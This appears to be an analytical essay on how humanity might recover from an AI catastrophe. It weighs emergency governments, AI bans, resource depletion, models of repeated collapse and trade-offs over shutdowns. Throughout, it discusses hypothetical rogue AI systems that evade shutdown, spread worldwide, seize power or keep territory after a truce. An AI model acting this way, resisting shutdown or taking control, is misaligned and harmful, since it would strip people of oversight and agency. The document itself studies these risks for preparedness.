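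A bad period would matter less if people everywhere eventually arrived at the same good values. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, his essays cast doubt on this, arguing that the best possible future is a narrow target that people would have to aim at deliberately and might well miss. Forethought's *Better Futures* also discusses whether groups with different values could get a good result by trading and compromising. A single emergency government might leave no independent groups to trade with.

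Rebuilding can make this danger worse. In the shutdown case, survivors have a tenth of their former industry and probably couldn't build an automated police force, so their rulers would still depend on human followers. In the emergency-rule case, industry and obedient AI have both returned, so the government has much of what it would need to make its rule permanent.

### Worse by whose standard?

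So far, "worse" has mostly meant worse by the standards of people today. That standard fits the idea of recovery, which means getting back something that people had before, but it counts every later change of values as a loss. Many Europeans in 1700 would have considered votes for women a sign of moral decay. Gelfand and colleagues observe that people in tight and loose cultures could each see the other system as unjust and fundamentally immoral, and the same could be true of people before and after a catastrophe.

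Today's values may also be badly wrong. The EA Forum entry suggests that the lives of some farmed animals already resemble a dystopia. If that is right, survivors who restored our moral outlook exactly would also repeat one of its worst mistakes.

The survivors could instead judge whether their own society has recovered. They have to live in it, and they know things about the catastrophe that we don't. But if their approval were enough, a dystopia that its people wanted would count as recovery by definition. A government could also raise approval by censoring the schools for 50 years.

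It might be better to ask what people would endorse after free reflection, with accurate information, a chance to hear opposing views and no fear of punishment. Approval that depended on censorship wouldn't count. But nobody can observe the result of such reflection, and people who started from different values might reflect carefully and still disagree. The EA Forum entry gives the extreme example of a world where everyone always lives as well as the most privileged people in rich countries do today. Most people would be delighted with it, but a classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia, because most of the possible happiness would be permanently lost.

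Free reflection still seems the best of these standards, provided that we use it mainly to judge the conditions survivors live under. We can't know what they would conclude after a century of open debate, but we can often tell whether they are free to debate. We can also condemn slavery or massacres without waiting for that debate, because the victims survived the catastrophe too, and a standard based on what survivors think has to include them.

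### When a change of values is damage

Some apparent changes in values are only changes in circumstance. People who ration food after a catastrophe may care about freedom as much as before, but have less food. Gelfand and colleagues think strict norms may partly serve a purpose where threats are common. One way to tell whether the underlying values have changed is to see whether the rules relax as the danger falls.

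If values have changed, it matters how they changed and whether people can still object. The same change could be healthy in one society and damaging in another.

| Change among the survivors | Adaptation, or ordinary moral change | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on computers | Communities debate the limits and loosen them as the danger falls | Questioning the limits is a crime |
| Stronger loyalty to the local group | Neighbours share food and childcare | Refugees from the country that built the AI get no help |
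| Less interest in economic growth | People hear the case for growth and prefer more free time | Schools hide what the old economy could do |

A change that began in fear isn't necessarily damage. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 largely in reaction to the horrors of the Second World War. Survivors of an AI catastrophe might likewise come to care more about strangers abroad or people not yet born. That could be a real improvement, though it wouldn't make the catastrophe any less terrible.

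People can debate freely and still vote for something cruel, but free debate makes that mistake easier to correct.

### Judging the emergency-rule case

Suppose an emergency government has been in power for five years. Most people today would say that the survivors have worse institutions than before. Many survivors might disagree, because they remember the catastrophe and are grateful to the people who ended it. By the sixtieth year, nearly everyone has grown up under the government, and a survey finds that 90% approve of it. If we judged the institutions by the survivors' opinions, we would conclude that they had become excellent, even though nothing about them had improved.

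The 90% figure is weak evidence if critics can't publish and nobody can vote the government out. Getting better evidence would require the government to open its archives, let its opponents broadcast, and hold a vote that it would obey. If people then chose to keep a very strong executive and could reconsider ten years later, they would no longer be living under emergency rule, though outsiders might dislike their unusual constitution. A government might have a good reason to refuse such a vote early on, if its power was all that kept the AI contained, but that reason would become harder to believe with each decade.

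The emergency government might also have better values than the governments it replaced. For example, it could end extreme poverty and protect animals from cruelty. We could fairly count these as moral gains and still judge the institutions worse, because the gains would depend on the character of a few rulers and their successors.

Humanity's prospects depend mostly on how likely later generations are to be able to end the arrangement. A government that still holds elections it can lose, as Hungary's did, might have close to the 20% chance of permanence used in the earlier calculation. If a government's police and courts were machines built to obey it, that chance would be much closer to 90%, even if its citizens were happier.

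## What if the survivors are left in a worse technological position?

Survivors with good values and free institutions may have less to work with than people had before the catastrophe. Earlier generations may have used up the fuel and ore that were easy to reach. The survivors may be keeping computers off for safety, or may have permanently banned advanced AI. AI systems that nobody could defeat may still own part of the world. These losses differ greatly in how serious they are and whether anyone could reverse them.

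### Used-up resources

An AI catastrophe wouldn't burn much coal, but survivors would have to start with the poorer deposits that earlier generations left. Coal and oil take many millions of years to form, and the Earth makes no new uranium. In notes to the book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the chance of recovering from a collapse at 95% or more with present resources, and at under 90% if people had used up the easily reached fossil fuels. These estimates are one person's judgement, but if they are right, losing the fuel would at least double the chance of failure, and recovery would still be much more likely than failure.

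People scatter other resources without destroying them. Farmers spread phosphorus on their fields, and much of it washes into lakes and the sea, where it is very hard to recover. Every living thing needs phosphorus, and nothing can replace it. The EA Forum author Arepo estimates very roughly that the remaining supply might be enough for 2 to 14 civilizations, if each used it at today's rate for 100 to 200 years.

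Scrap metal would help survivors, but only for a while. Arepo assumes that each round of recycling loses 5% of the metal. At that rate, about half is left after 13 rounds (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), or 130 years if a society recycles its metal every decade. Much of the unused metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years. So survivors who rebuilt within a century could have plenty of scrap, while those who took the 5,000 years that Jehn estimates would find very little. A long gap would have some advantages, since forests would regrow and much of the extra carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere.

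A nuclear war would burn or scatter a lot of useful material, whereas an emergency shutdown would leave most of it in place. After a shutdown, survivors would have far more refined metal above ground than any preindustrial society had. If they could also keep making solar panels and reactors, they would hardly need coal. Which resources people can use depends on what they know how to do, so depletion is worst for survivors who also lose their skills.

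### Computers that stay off

If survivors keep computers off for safety, they lose what the machines did until they can neutralize the rogue system or build clean machines. In the meantime, they could replace some of it with clerks, paper files and radio, which once did much of this work. Nobody could design a modern chip that way, though, or forecast the weather a week ahead. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, survivors don't need to recreate today's technologies to recover.

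The longer computers stay off, the harder this loss is to reverse, because the people who know how to run a chip factory would die without passing on the skill. After 60 years, the danger might be gone, but survivors might have to relearn an entire industry.

They would also have to explain to their descendants why the computers were off. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) mentions research on how to warn people in the far future about buried nuclear waste, which requires a message that lasts and that people understand correctly. A warning about computers would be harder to write, because it would also need to explain when people could safely ignore it.

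Survivors might not need to keep all their computers off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would keep present AI services running but stop anyone from building much stronger ones. It would forbid training a system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and inspectors would monitor training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Similar rules might let hospitals and power stations use computers again, but the survivors would need stricter checks, because running a hidden copy of the rogue system might take far less computing power than training a new system.

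### When a ban is prudent delay

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want their treaty to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They quote a 2025 public statement proposing that a prohibition be lifted once there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Such a ban would delay progress, whereas in what Bostrom calls plateauing, progress levels off far below technological maturity and never resumes.

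An example with invented numbers shows how a delay can help and how it can last too long. Suppose that building advanced AI now has a 30% chance of ending in permanent disaster, and that research during a ban would cut this to 10% within 50 years. Suppose also that other dangers, such as war, have a 0.1% chance of causing permanent disaster each year until people build safe AI, and no chance afterwards.

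| Choice | Calculation | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.7 | 70% |
| Ban for 50 years and do the research | 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.9 | 86% |
| Ban for 50 years and learn nothing | 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.7 | 67% |
| Ban for 1,000 years and do the research | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9 | 33% |

With these numbers, a ban is better than building now if it produces the research and lasts less than about 250 years. A ban that teaches people nothing is worse than building now, however short it is. Bostrom similarly compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could use less fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out.

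*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds the same thing for a lab that pauses development. If the lab learns nothing and its computing power doesn't grow, the pause adds δw to the total hazard, where δ is the length of the pause in months and w is the monthly hazard from the model it already has. If computing power keeps growing, the lab can catch up faster afterwards, and an early pause may reduce risk even without new knowledge. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard but later reduces it by 0.201, while a pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total. This result assumes that hurrying to catch up isn't disproportionately dangerous.

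A delay also costs the lives of people who might have benefited from advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent medicine could raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

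(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would have good reason to think the risk was high, so they should probably wait longer than his typical case suggests.

This calculation counts only the interests of people already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that choosing the best timing would also require weighing other important considerations. If we count all future generations equally, a delay of centuries does very little harm as long as it makes success more likely. The two views therefore differ on a long ban, but both generally weigh against a permanent one. In Bostrom's model, never building superintelligence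 is best only if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

Survivors who decline to build advanced AI haven't necessarily plateaued. By Bostrom's definition, a civilization can be technologically mature without using every technology, as long as it could develop and deploy any of them quickly and easily. So survivors who learned how to build safe AI and freely decided against it could still reach maturity.

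But a ban is easier to break if people preserve that knowledge. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could undermine the limits on chips. If survivors went further and also banned the research needed to show that AI could be safe, nobody could meet the conditions for lifting the ban, and it could become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

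The survivors in the ban case have both free institutions and a permanent ban, which are hard to reconcile because free parliaments can usually repeal earlier laws. A permanent ban would need enforcement that kept working after people changed their minds, such as surveillance of every laboratory by a body that voters could not remove. Bostrom gives a regime like this as a possible cause of plateauing.

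The ban on advanced AI is a prudent delay as long as people can still study, debate and lift it, even if it is legally permanent. It becomes plateauing when they no longer can and the ban keeps them far below technological maturity. The ban might not hold them that far back, since people could perhaps settle space or cure ageing without advanced AI, only much more slowly.

### What surviving AIs keep

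A war against AI systems could end in a truce that left the systems with land, factories or mines. Survivors could rebuild everything on their own side of the border and still have permanently fewer resources than before the war. Bostrom argues that a mature civilization could make most of what it needs from basic physical resources, but the available energy would set a hard limit on what it could produce. Better technology could not make up for the lost resources, because a civilization that had kept them all could use the same technology.

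The division of space may matter more than the division of the Earth. Bostrom estimates that a civilization starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Suppose one peace treaty gives the AIs 90% of the Earth but divides space equally, while another gives people the whole Earth and the AIs everything beyond it. Most survivors would probably prefer the second treaty and might live very comfortably under it, but they would have given up nearly all the resources their descendants could have used.

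People might be able to buy back land on Earth or negotiate for it. Distant space would be much harder to regain, because people could never overtake AI spacecraft that had left centuries earlier at close to the speed of light. A promise to share space would be of little use unless it took effect before the AIs left.

Divided ownership can also lead both sides to waste resources. Bostrom notes that even if war never breaks out, both sides spend on weapons and lose the benefits of cooperation, and that a race to colonize space could use up resources. People with half the resources might therefore achieve less than half of what they could with all of them. If value rises in proportion to resources, though, a secure half share is still worth more than fighting on with a 40% chance of keeping everything.

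### Why one recovery may not be enough

Survivors who rebuild completely can again make the kinds of technology that brought down their predecessors, so they can collapse again. The extreme case is Bostrom's recurrent collapse, in which the cycle repeats until humanity dies out.

AI partly fits Bostrom's description of what could cause repeated collapse. Any civilization that rebuilt computers could probably build advanced AI eventually, so the danger would return. But the cause must also leave survivors every time, and it is hard to see why a series of hostile AIs would all do so. Bostrom adds that if long series of cycles were common, it would be surprising for us to be living in the first one. This is fairly weak evidence against such cycles, since somebody has to live in the first.

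Blanco and colleagues simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. In two of them, a civilization uses up no resources and never collapses. In the other eight, it uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a while and restarts with a fixed share of the original stock. In seven of the ten futures, the civilization collapsed in every run.

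In one future, called Ouroboros, for example, the civilization starts with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it gets back 35% of the stock, or 280 units, which last only about 215 years. If it got back 60%, the second period would last about 370 years.

In most of the futures, the rate of resource use and the share of resources restored affected the outcome most. How much technology survived a collapse had almost no effect, but that is because, in the equations, the level of technology never affects how fast resources run out or how many come back. Blanco and colleagues also chose their numbers to fit the stories rather than basing them on observation, and assumed that every civilization restarts. The simulation illustrates how a recovery can be shorter-lived than the civilization before it, but it can't show how likely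 that is.

### Arepo's models

Arepo complains that researchers who study collapse ask how likely survivors are to rebuild, but hardly ever how likely a rebuilt civilization is to succeed. Arepo defines success as settling other star systems, after which hardly any disaster could destroy everyone. Before that, a civilization goes through the "time of perils", when its people can wreck it but have no independent settlements elsewhere.

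Arepo represents this with three versions of a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability of moving from each one to each of the others. The main states are extinction, preindustrial society, industrial society, the time of perils, a civilization on several planets, and one spread among the stars.

- In the cyclical model, the probabilities are the same every time. A civilization that reaches the time of perils for the fifth time has the same chance of success as one that reaches it for the first.
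- In the decay model, they depend on how many collapses have already happened. Later civilizations may have fewer resources, though they may also be more cautious.
- The perils-focused model also splits the time of perils into years of progress, so that it can include smaller setbacks. If the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2% to the risk. If a collapse would lower the chance of success by 20%, the depression lowers it by about 0.4%.

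In the decay model, the best way to help survivors depends on how quickly the odds of success fall from one attempt to the next. If they fall fast, humanity has only a few realistic attempts, and saving reusable resources for later civilizations may be more valuable than helping the next one rebuild quickly. If the odds hardly change but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, a mild but lasting harm such as pollution could matter a great deal, because it would slightly lower the odds of every attempt.

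In 2024 Arepo published two calculators that estimate the chance of eventual success from people's guesses about these probabilities. The simple one uses a revised cyclical model, and the full one allows much more detail. One set of guesses came from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters.

| Source of the guesses | Chance of success from today's position | Chance from a preindustrial state after a collapse | Loss as a share of the loss from extinction |
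|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple calculator | 0.52 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Arepo, full calculator, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Arepo, full calculator, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 17% |
| Denkenberger, full calculator | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% |

In Arepo's simple estimate, a civilization that has returned to the time of perils still has only a 0.28 chance, compared with 0.52 today. Rebuilding nearly everything has restored very little of its prospects. But the calculators only work out what people's assumptions imply, and Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses. The spread from 17% to 56% shows how much the results depend on them.

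### Harder to climb each time

Arepo's essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025) compares civilization to people who live on apples from an enormously tall tree. Each civilization picks the lowest fruit, so the next one needs longer ladders to get the same amount of food. The chance that civilization number k gets through the dangerous stage without collapsing is

(1 − r)^(N × f^(k − 1))

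where r is the yearly risk of collapse, N is the number of years the stage would take our civilization, and f is "friction", the factor by which progress slows after each collapse.

On one of the essay's more hopeful assumptions, the annual risk r is 0.1% and the dangerous stage lasts N = 120 years, of which we have already survived 80. Our chance of surviving the rest is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. A rebuilt civilization would have to go through all 120 years, so its chance would be 89% even with no friction slowing its progress. If progress took four times as long, its chance would fall to 62%, and at sixteen times as long, to 15%. In that last case, Arepo considers the collapse about 84% as bad as extinction, since (96 − 15)/96 ≈ 0.84. Arepo thinks it is extremely hard to estimate friction even to within a factor of ten.

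The formula assumes that each year brings some danger, so a slower civilization faces more of it. If the danger came from each new invention instead, slower progress wouldn't increase it and might give people time to prepare. Both kinds of danger probably exist. The chance of an accidental nuclear war adds up over the years that the weapons exist, but the risk from a new type of AI may depend more on how carefully people introduce it than on how long they took to invent it.

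One commenter objected that the apple tree illustrates a different problem. Without the low fruit, it is harder to rebuild the tall ladders, but a civilization that rebuilds them is as well off as before. On this view, using up resources lowers the chance of rebuilding but has little effect on what follows. Arepo accepted the criticism of the comparison but maintained that progress beyond today's technology might be harder too. The objection seems right about coal, which a civilization may need mainly to get started, but less convincing for phosphorus and copper, which an advanced economy still needs.

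### Grilo's reply

Vasco Grilo, replying to the calculators, was far more optimistic about what follows a catastrophe. Grilo defines full recovery as returning to our present state with roughly our current chance of becoming a benevolent interstellar civilization. This definition is demanding because survivors must restore their prospects as well as their technology.

Even so, Grilo puts the chance of failing to recover fully at about 0.05% if everyone died in a repeat of the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The calculation assumes that another intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, which is twice the time since that extinction, and that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years:

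e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.0005

If some people survived, Grilo thinks the chance of failure would be lower still.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the Earth will stay suitable for intelligent life for another billion years. Arepo replied that it might stay suitable for only 100 to 500 million. Grilo's formula gives a 2% chance that no intelligent species would appear within 500 million years, and a 47% chance that none would appear within 100 million. For recovery to be full, Grilo also has to assume that the new species would build a civilization with prospects as good as ours, which the formula doesn't estimate. The main argument for this assumption is that we have no particular reason to expect the species' values to be worse than ours.

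Grilo also considers extinction or permanent collapse so unlikely that the risk of two catastrophes in a row hardly matters. But for survivors of the first, the relevant risk is the chance of a second, and the first would be evidence that such disasters are easier to cause than people thought. Grilo's figures also explicitly exclude catastrophes involving transformative AI, so they are little reassurance after an AI catastrophe.

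### An example with repeated attempts

A simpler model than Arepo's is enough to show when a complete rebuild restores humanity's prospects. Suppose that each attempt at the dangerous stage has a 0.5 chance of ending in lasting security, a 0.1 chance of permanent failure, such as extinction, and a 0.4 chance of collapse. Survivors rebuild after 0.9 of collapses and then try again. If the odds never change, the chance P of eventual security is the same at the start of every attempt:

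P = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × P

The first term is the chance of succeeding on this attempt, and the second is the chance of collapsing, rebuilding and succeeding later. Solving the equation gives P = 0.5/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.78.

If the odds change after the first collapse and then stay the same, we need one chance for the first attempt, P₁, and another for later ones, P₂:

P₁ = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × P₂

P₂ = s/(1 − 0.9c)

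where s and c are the chances of security and collapse on each later attempt. Depleted resources might change the later odds to 0.25 for security, 0.1 for permanent failure and 0.65 for collapse. More careful survivors might have odds of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Later attempts | Before the first collapse | Just after it | After a complete rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
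| Depleted resources | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| More careful survivors | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

If the odds stay the same, survivors who rebuild completely also fully restore their prospects. If resources are depleted, they could replace every hospital and factory, but their prospects would still be about a sixth lower than before the collapse. They would meet the second criterion, rebuilt capacity, but not the third, restored prospects.

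The careful survivors end up with better prospects than their predecessors had, but that doesn't make the collapse good. It killed people, and it lowered the chance of security from 0.81 to 0.77 before anyone had rebuilt.

The example also supports Bostrom's doubts about endless cycles. If the odds stay constant, the chance of ten rounds of collapse and rebuilding in a row is 0.36¹⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Repeated collapse is dangerous mainly because each round is another chance to never recover, and later rounds may have worse odds.

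### What the models leave out

The example treats every secure future as equally good. If the careful survivors reached security only through a permanent emergency government that halved the value of the future, their prospects would be 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43, which is lower than those of the survivors with depleted resources. Arepo's models have the same gap, since they cover the chance of reaching the stars but not how people would live there. Arepo acknowledges this and treats the quality of the future as a separate question. After an AI catastrophe, the two questions may be hard to separate, because the measures that prevent another collapse could also take away people's freedom.

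AI fits badly into a model of repeated attempts. Arepo expects that AGI would quickly lead to extinction, to lasting security, or to much the same world with a powerful new tool. Either of the first two outcomes would end the series of attempts. Survivors might also find a working copy of an advanced system in the ruins and face its dangers again before they had rebuilt much else. Arepo has proposed splitting each state into one before AGI and one after it, but left this out of the first calculators. Those calculators also have no state for people who can build advanced AI and choose not to, or for people who share the Earth with the systems that defeated them.

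## What should give way when the criteria conflict?

Survivors may have to give up some of one kind of recovery to get more of another. A government can stop a rogue AI by cutting off electricity that hospitals need. It can hand reconstruction to AI systems that work faster than people, and later find that nobody can take the work back. Or it can put one authority in charge of preventing another disaster and leave later generations with rulers they can't remove.

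### Cutting the power to regain control

In the shutdown case, people regained control by doing enormous damage themselves. Gruetzemacher proposes using each class of containment only when the threat is roughly as serious as the damage the containment would do. Closing one data centre does little damage, so a modest threat would justify it. Shutting down power across whole countries would itself be a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher suggests reserving it for threats such as the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

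The rule makes most sense if it refers to the damage a system threatens to do. If deaths are doubling every day, a government that waits until they equal the cost of a shutdown will face twice as many a day later. It also has to allow for false alarms and for shutdowns that fail. Let D be the deaths the system would cause if it is as dangerous as people fear, p the chance that it is, q the chance that a shutdown would stop it in time, and C the deaths from the shutdown. Counting only deaths, the shutdown is worth it if

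p × q × D > C

Suppose D is 100 million and C is 20 million. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the shutdown saves 30 million lives on average and kills 20 million people. If q is only 0.3, it saves 15 million on average and does more harm than good, even though D is still five times C.

There is little reason to be confident that q would be high. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic measures against a system that had spread worldwide and concluded that none was likely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet, for example, would badly disrupt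 essential services and probably still leave parts of the network running.

Vermeer adds that the most destructive measures must reduce the AI's ability to threaten people more than they reduce people's ability to keep fighting it. The harm from a failed shutdown could therefore exceed C, because if the AI survived, people who had crippled their own power and communications would be less able to stop whatever it did next.

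C is hard to estimate too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a role-playing exercise at RAND. About 50 people took part, a third of them current or former US officials. They played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and had spread around the world. In every run they wanted to shut down machines that might be infected. They expected their emergency measures to have significant social and economic side effects, but couldn't say how large. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

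An exercise like this suggests that a real government might have to apply Gruetzemacher's rule under pressure to act and without a usable figure for C. It can't measure the harm a shutdown would do.

A shutdown also does more harm the longer people take to neutralize the threat. Suppose it kills a million people a week, and lifting it too early would kill 30 million on average. Engineers say they need five more weeks, so the government sensibly keeps the shutdown in place. If they give the same estimate eight times in a row, 40 million people will have died to save 30 million, although each extension looked right at the time. By the third or fourth extension, the government should have stopped believing the estimate and started looking for another way out, such as replacing the infected machines.

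Even perfect estimates of deaths wouldn't be enough to apply the rule if the system seemed likely to take power permanently but kill hardly anyone. Gruetzemacher counts disempowerment as a harm that can justify a shutdown, so someone would have to decide how many deaths are worth accepting to prevent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki measure survival, capacity and agency separately and provide no way to weigh one against another.

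### Letting AI systems rebuild

In the AI-run case, the systems seized power before they rebuilt anything. Survivors elsewhere might freely choose to have AI systems they trust do the rebuilding. Suppose those systems could restart the fertilizer plants in two years, while human engineers would need ten. Refusing the help could mean years of famine. Survivors who accept it give up very little control at first, because they can still take the work back. They lose that ability later, as the engineers retire and nobody replaces them.

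Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making. That would require keeping human expertise, knowledge of how their institutions work, and ways for people to deliberate together. Because no single step in a gradual loss of control looks catastrophic, Moon and Boudreaux also advise tracking how many of the people and systems that can jointly settle a decision are still human.

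Keeping this ability might take fairly few resources. Suppose a region needs 2,000 engineers to run its power grid without AI, but has only 1,500, and 60 retire each year. With no training, it would have 900 left in ten years, but training 110 a year would bring it to 2,000, and the AI could run the grid in the meantime. The engineers would also need practice, but a plant that produced nothing during a week of manual drills would lose only about 2% of its annual output. So survivors can accept a great deal of help from AI without giving up control, provided they fund a human reserve while food and labour are still short, which is when a government would be most tempted to cut it.

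Gruetzemacher warns that a recovery should not make it harder to respond to the next incident, and dependence on AI is a less obvious way this could happen. If survivors put the same AI system into every power station and hospital, switching it off will do far more damage than before. Under Gruetzemacher's own rule, people would then have to tolerate worse behaviour from the system before shutting it down made sense.

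### Putting one authority in charge

A single authority could inspect every data centre and act quickly against a new rogue system. It might prevent a second catastrophe that rival governments would have allowed through suspicion or delay. In the emergency-rule case, getting this protection means accepting an authority that nobody can remove.

Gruetzemacher judges a recovery partly by whether people can still change their approach afterwards. By this standard, a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power or closes off future options is inadequate, however fast it was. The standard draws on *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which emphasizes strategic optionality, meaning keeping different courses of action open. That work is about preparing for transformative AI, and Gruetzemacher applies its idea to recovery.

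They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and if there is enough stability among competing powers to make that possible. In an introduction to a Chinese translation of the paper, Yuan (2026) highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course. That shared aim may be a realistic basis for cooperation between governments. But a state can keep its options open even when its citizens have none, so optionality as a standard for recovery has to apply to people as well as states.

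It makes more sense to read the standard as a warning against closing options that later generations couldn't reopen than as a ban on closing any option, since every law closes some. Even then, calling any concentration of power inadequate seems too strict, because a temporary one might improve humanity's prospects.

For example, suppose a good future is worth 1, and without a central authority there is a 20% chance that another AI disaster destroys it. Prospects are then 0.8. An authority would cut that chance to 5%, but there is a chance k that its rule becomes permanent, which would halve the value of the future. Prospects with the authority are

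0.95 × (1 − 0.5k)

An emergency government would raise prospects above 0.8 as long as k, its chance of becoming permanent, is below about 32%. One that can still lose elections, with a 20% chance of becoming permanent, would raise them to about 0.86. One with an automated police force and a 90% chance of becoming permanent would lower them to about 0.52. Both governments could have the same powers over AI.

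Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to reach a lasting "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals, ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control. A temporary authority would need a fixed end date, because the danger that justified it might never pass. Stix and colleagues recommend precautions such as testing systems before use, monitoring them and preparing emergency plans, none of which obviously requires a single ruler.

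### Control, lives or prospects first

Survivors could try to settle such conflicts by deciding in advance which kind of recovery takes priority. The possible answers differ mostly in their conditions.

| Choice | Control first | Lives and basic capacity first | Prospects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down power to stop a rogue AI | Yes, if nothing milder would work | Only if it saves more lives than it costs | Yes, if the AI is more likely than the shutdown to do permanent damage |
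| Let AI systems run reconstruction | Only if people can take the work back | Yes, if that is the quickest way to feed people | Yes, unless it is likely to end in permanent dependence |
| Give one authority emergency powers | Only if people can remove it | Yes, if it gets food and medicine moving | Yes, if it removes more risk than it creates |

The case for putting control first is that people can use it to repair everything else. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value".

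But people who starve while control is being restored never benefit from it. Suppose survivors can already stop every AI system, but want to replace the software that runs their ports, and a million people would die while the ports were closed. Under a strict rule that control comes first, they should go ahead, which seems monstrous. Defenders of the rule could reply that only the power to stop dangerous systems has to come first, since without it people might lose everything else, and that replacing systems and reforming institutions can wait. That is a good reply, but it means the rule wouldn't settle most of the decisions survivors would face after the first few weeks.

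Putting lives and basic capacity first better reflects what is urgent. People without water die within days, but work on a constitution can usually wait a year. Control also depends on capacity, because a society can't oversee its AI systems if its engineers and judges have died.

If survival always comes first, whoever has the food can demand anything in return. A government that followed this rule would accept an AI system's offer to feed the starving world in exchange for permanent authority over it, unless it expected the system to kill more people later than the famine would now. But it would have no reason to refuse a system that would keep everyone alive and well fed forever, so anyone who objects to AI rule even then must care about something besides lives and capacity.

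Someone might put prospects first because most of the value at stake may lie in the future, but the same reasoning can justify terrible things. If the future might contain 100 trillion people, then by this reasoning raising the chance of that future by one in 100,000 is worth a billion lives, which would justify letting 900 million people die today. Nobody can estimate a policy's long-term effects that precisely, so a ruler could make up an estimate to defend almost any cruelty.

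Such a ruler would probably be wrong about prospects too. People who saw their government sacrifice others on a guess would stop trusting it, and might hide food or even the location of an infected computer from it. Anyone can estimate only large differences in prospects with some confidence, such as whether humanity survives and whether later generations can replace their rulers. This reply would rule out most atrocities in practice. Many people will still feel that it gives the wrong reason for avoiding them, because letting 900 million people die would be wrong even if nobody ever found out.

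### Ruling out irreversible losses

It may be better to exclude some outcomes before ranking the rest. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens but must also avoid doing grave harm to people elsewhere. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that leaders should let catastrophic and irreversible risk limit which strategies are permissible, and make trade-offs only among those, rather than simply balancing the two duties.

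Survivors could borrow this structure by first rejecting any plan with a serious chance of causing extinction, irreversible collapse or rule that nobody can end. Among the remaining plans, they would choose the one that saved the most lives and restored food, water and medicine soonest. Faster growth and smaller improvements in control would come later. Under these rules, AI systems could rebuild the fertilizer plants as long as the region kept training its engineers. The rules would also allow an emergency government with a fixed end date, but not one with an automated police force.

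Sometimes every option will carry a risk of irreversible harm. If a rogue system has a 30% chance of taking permanent control, and a shutdown has a 2% chance of causing a permanent collapse, the survivors have to take the smaller risk. They would also have to decide how large a risk counts as serious, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

The offer of food in exchange for permanent authority is the hardest case for this approach, because the approach can require starving people to refuse. They should try to get the food on terms they could later revoke. If only one country faced the choice, it might reasonably accept, since the rest of humanity would stay free and might one day help it. But if the whole world had to choose between a famine that left free survivors and a ruler nobody could ever remove, this approach would favour the famine. Those who starved would have a strong complaint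 against whoever made that choice for them.

### What preparation can change

People could make many of these choices less painful by preparing before a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher recommends storing food and medical supplies and having spare sources of power to keep the harm from a shutdown survivable, in addition to the security engineering that keeps it physically possible to stop an AI.

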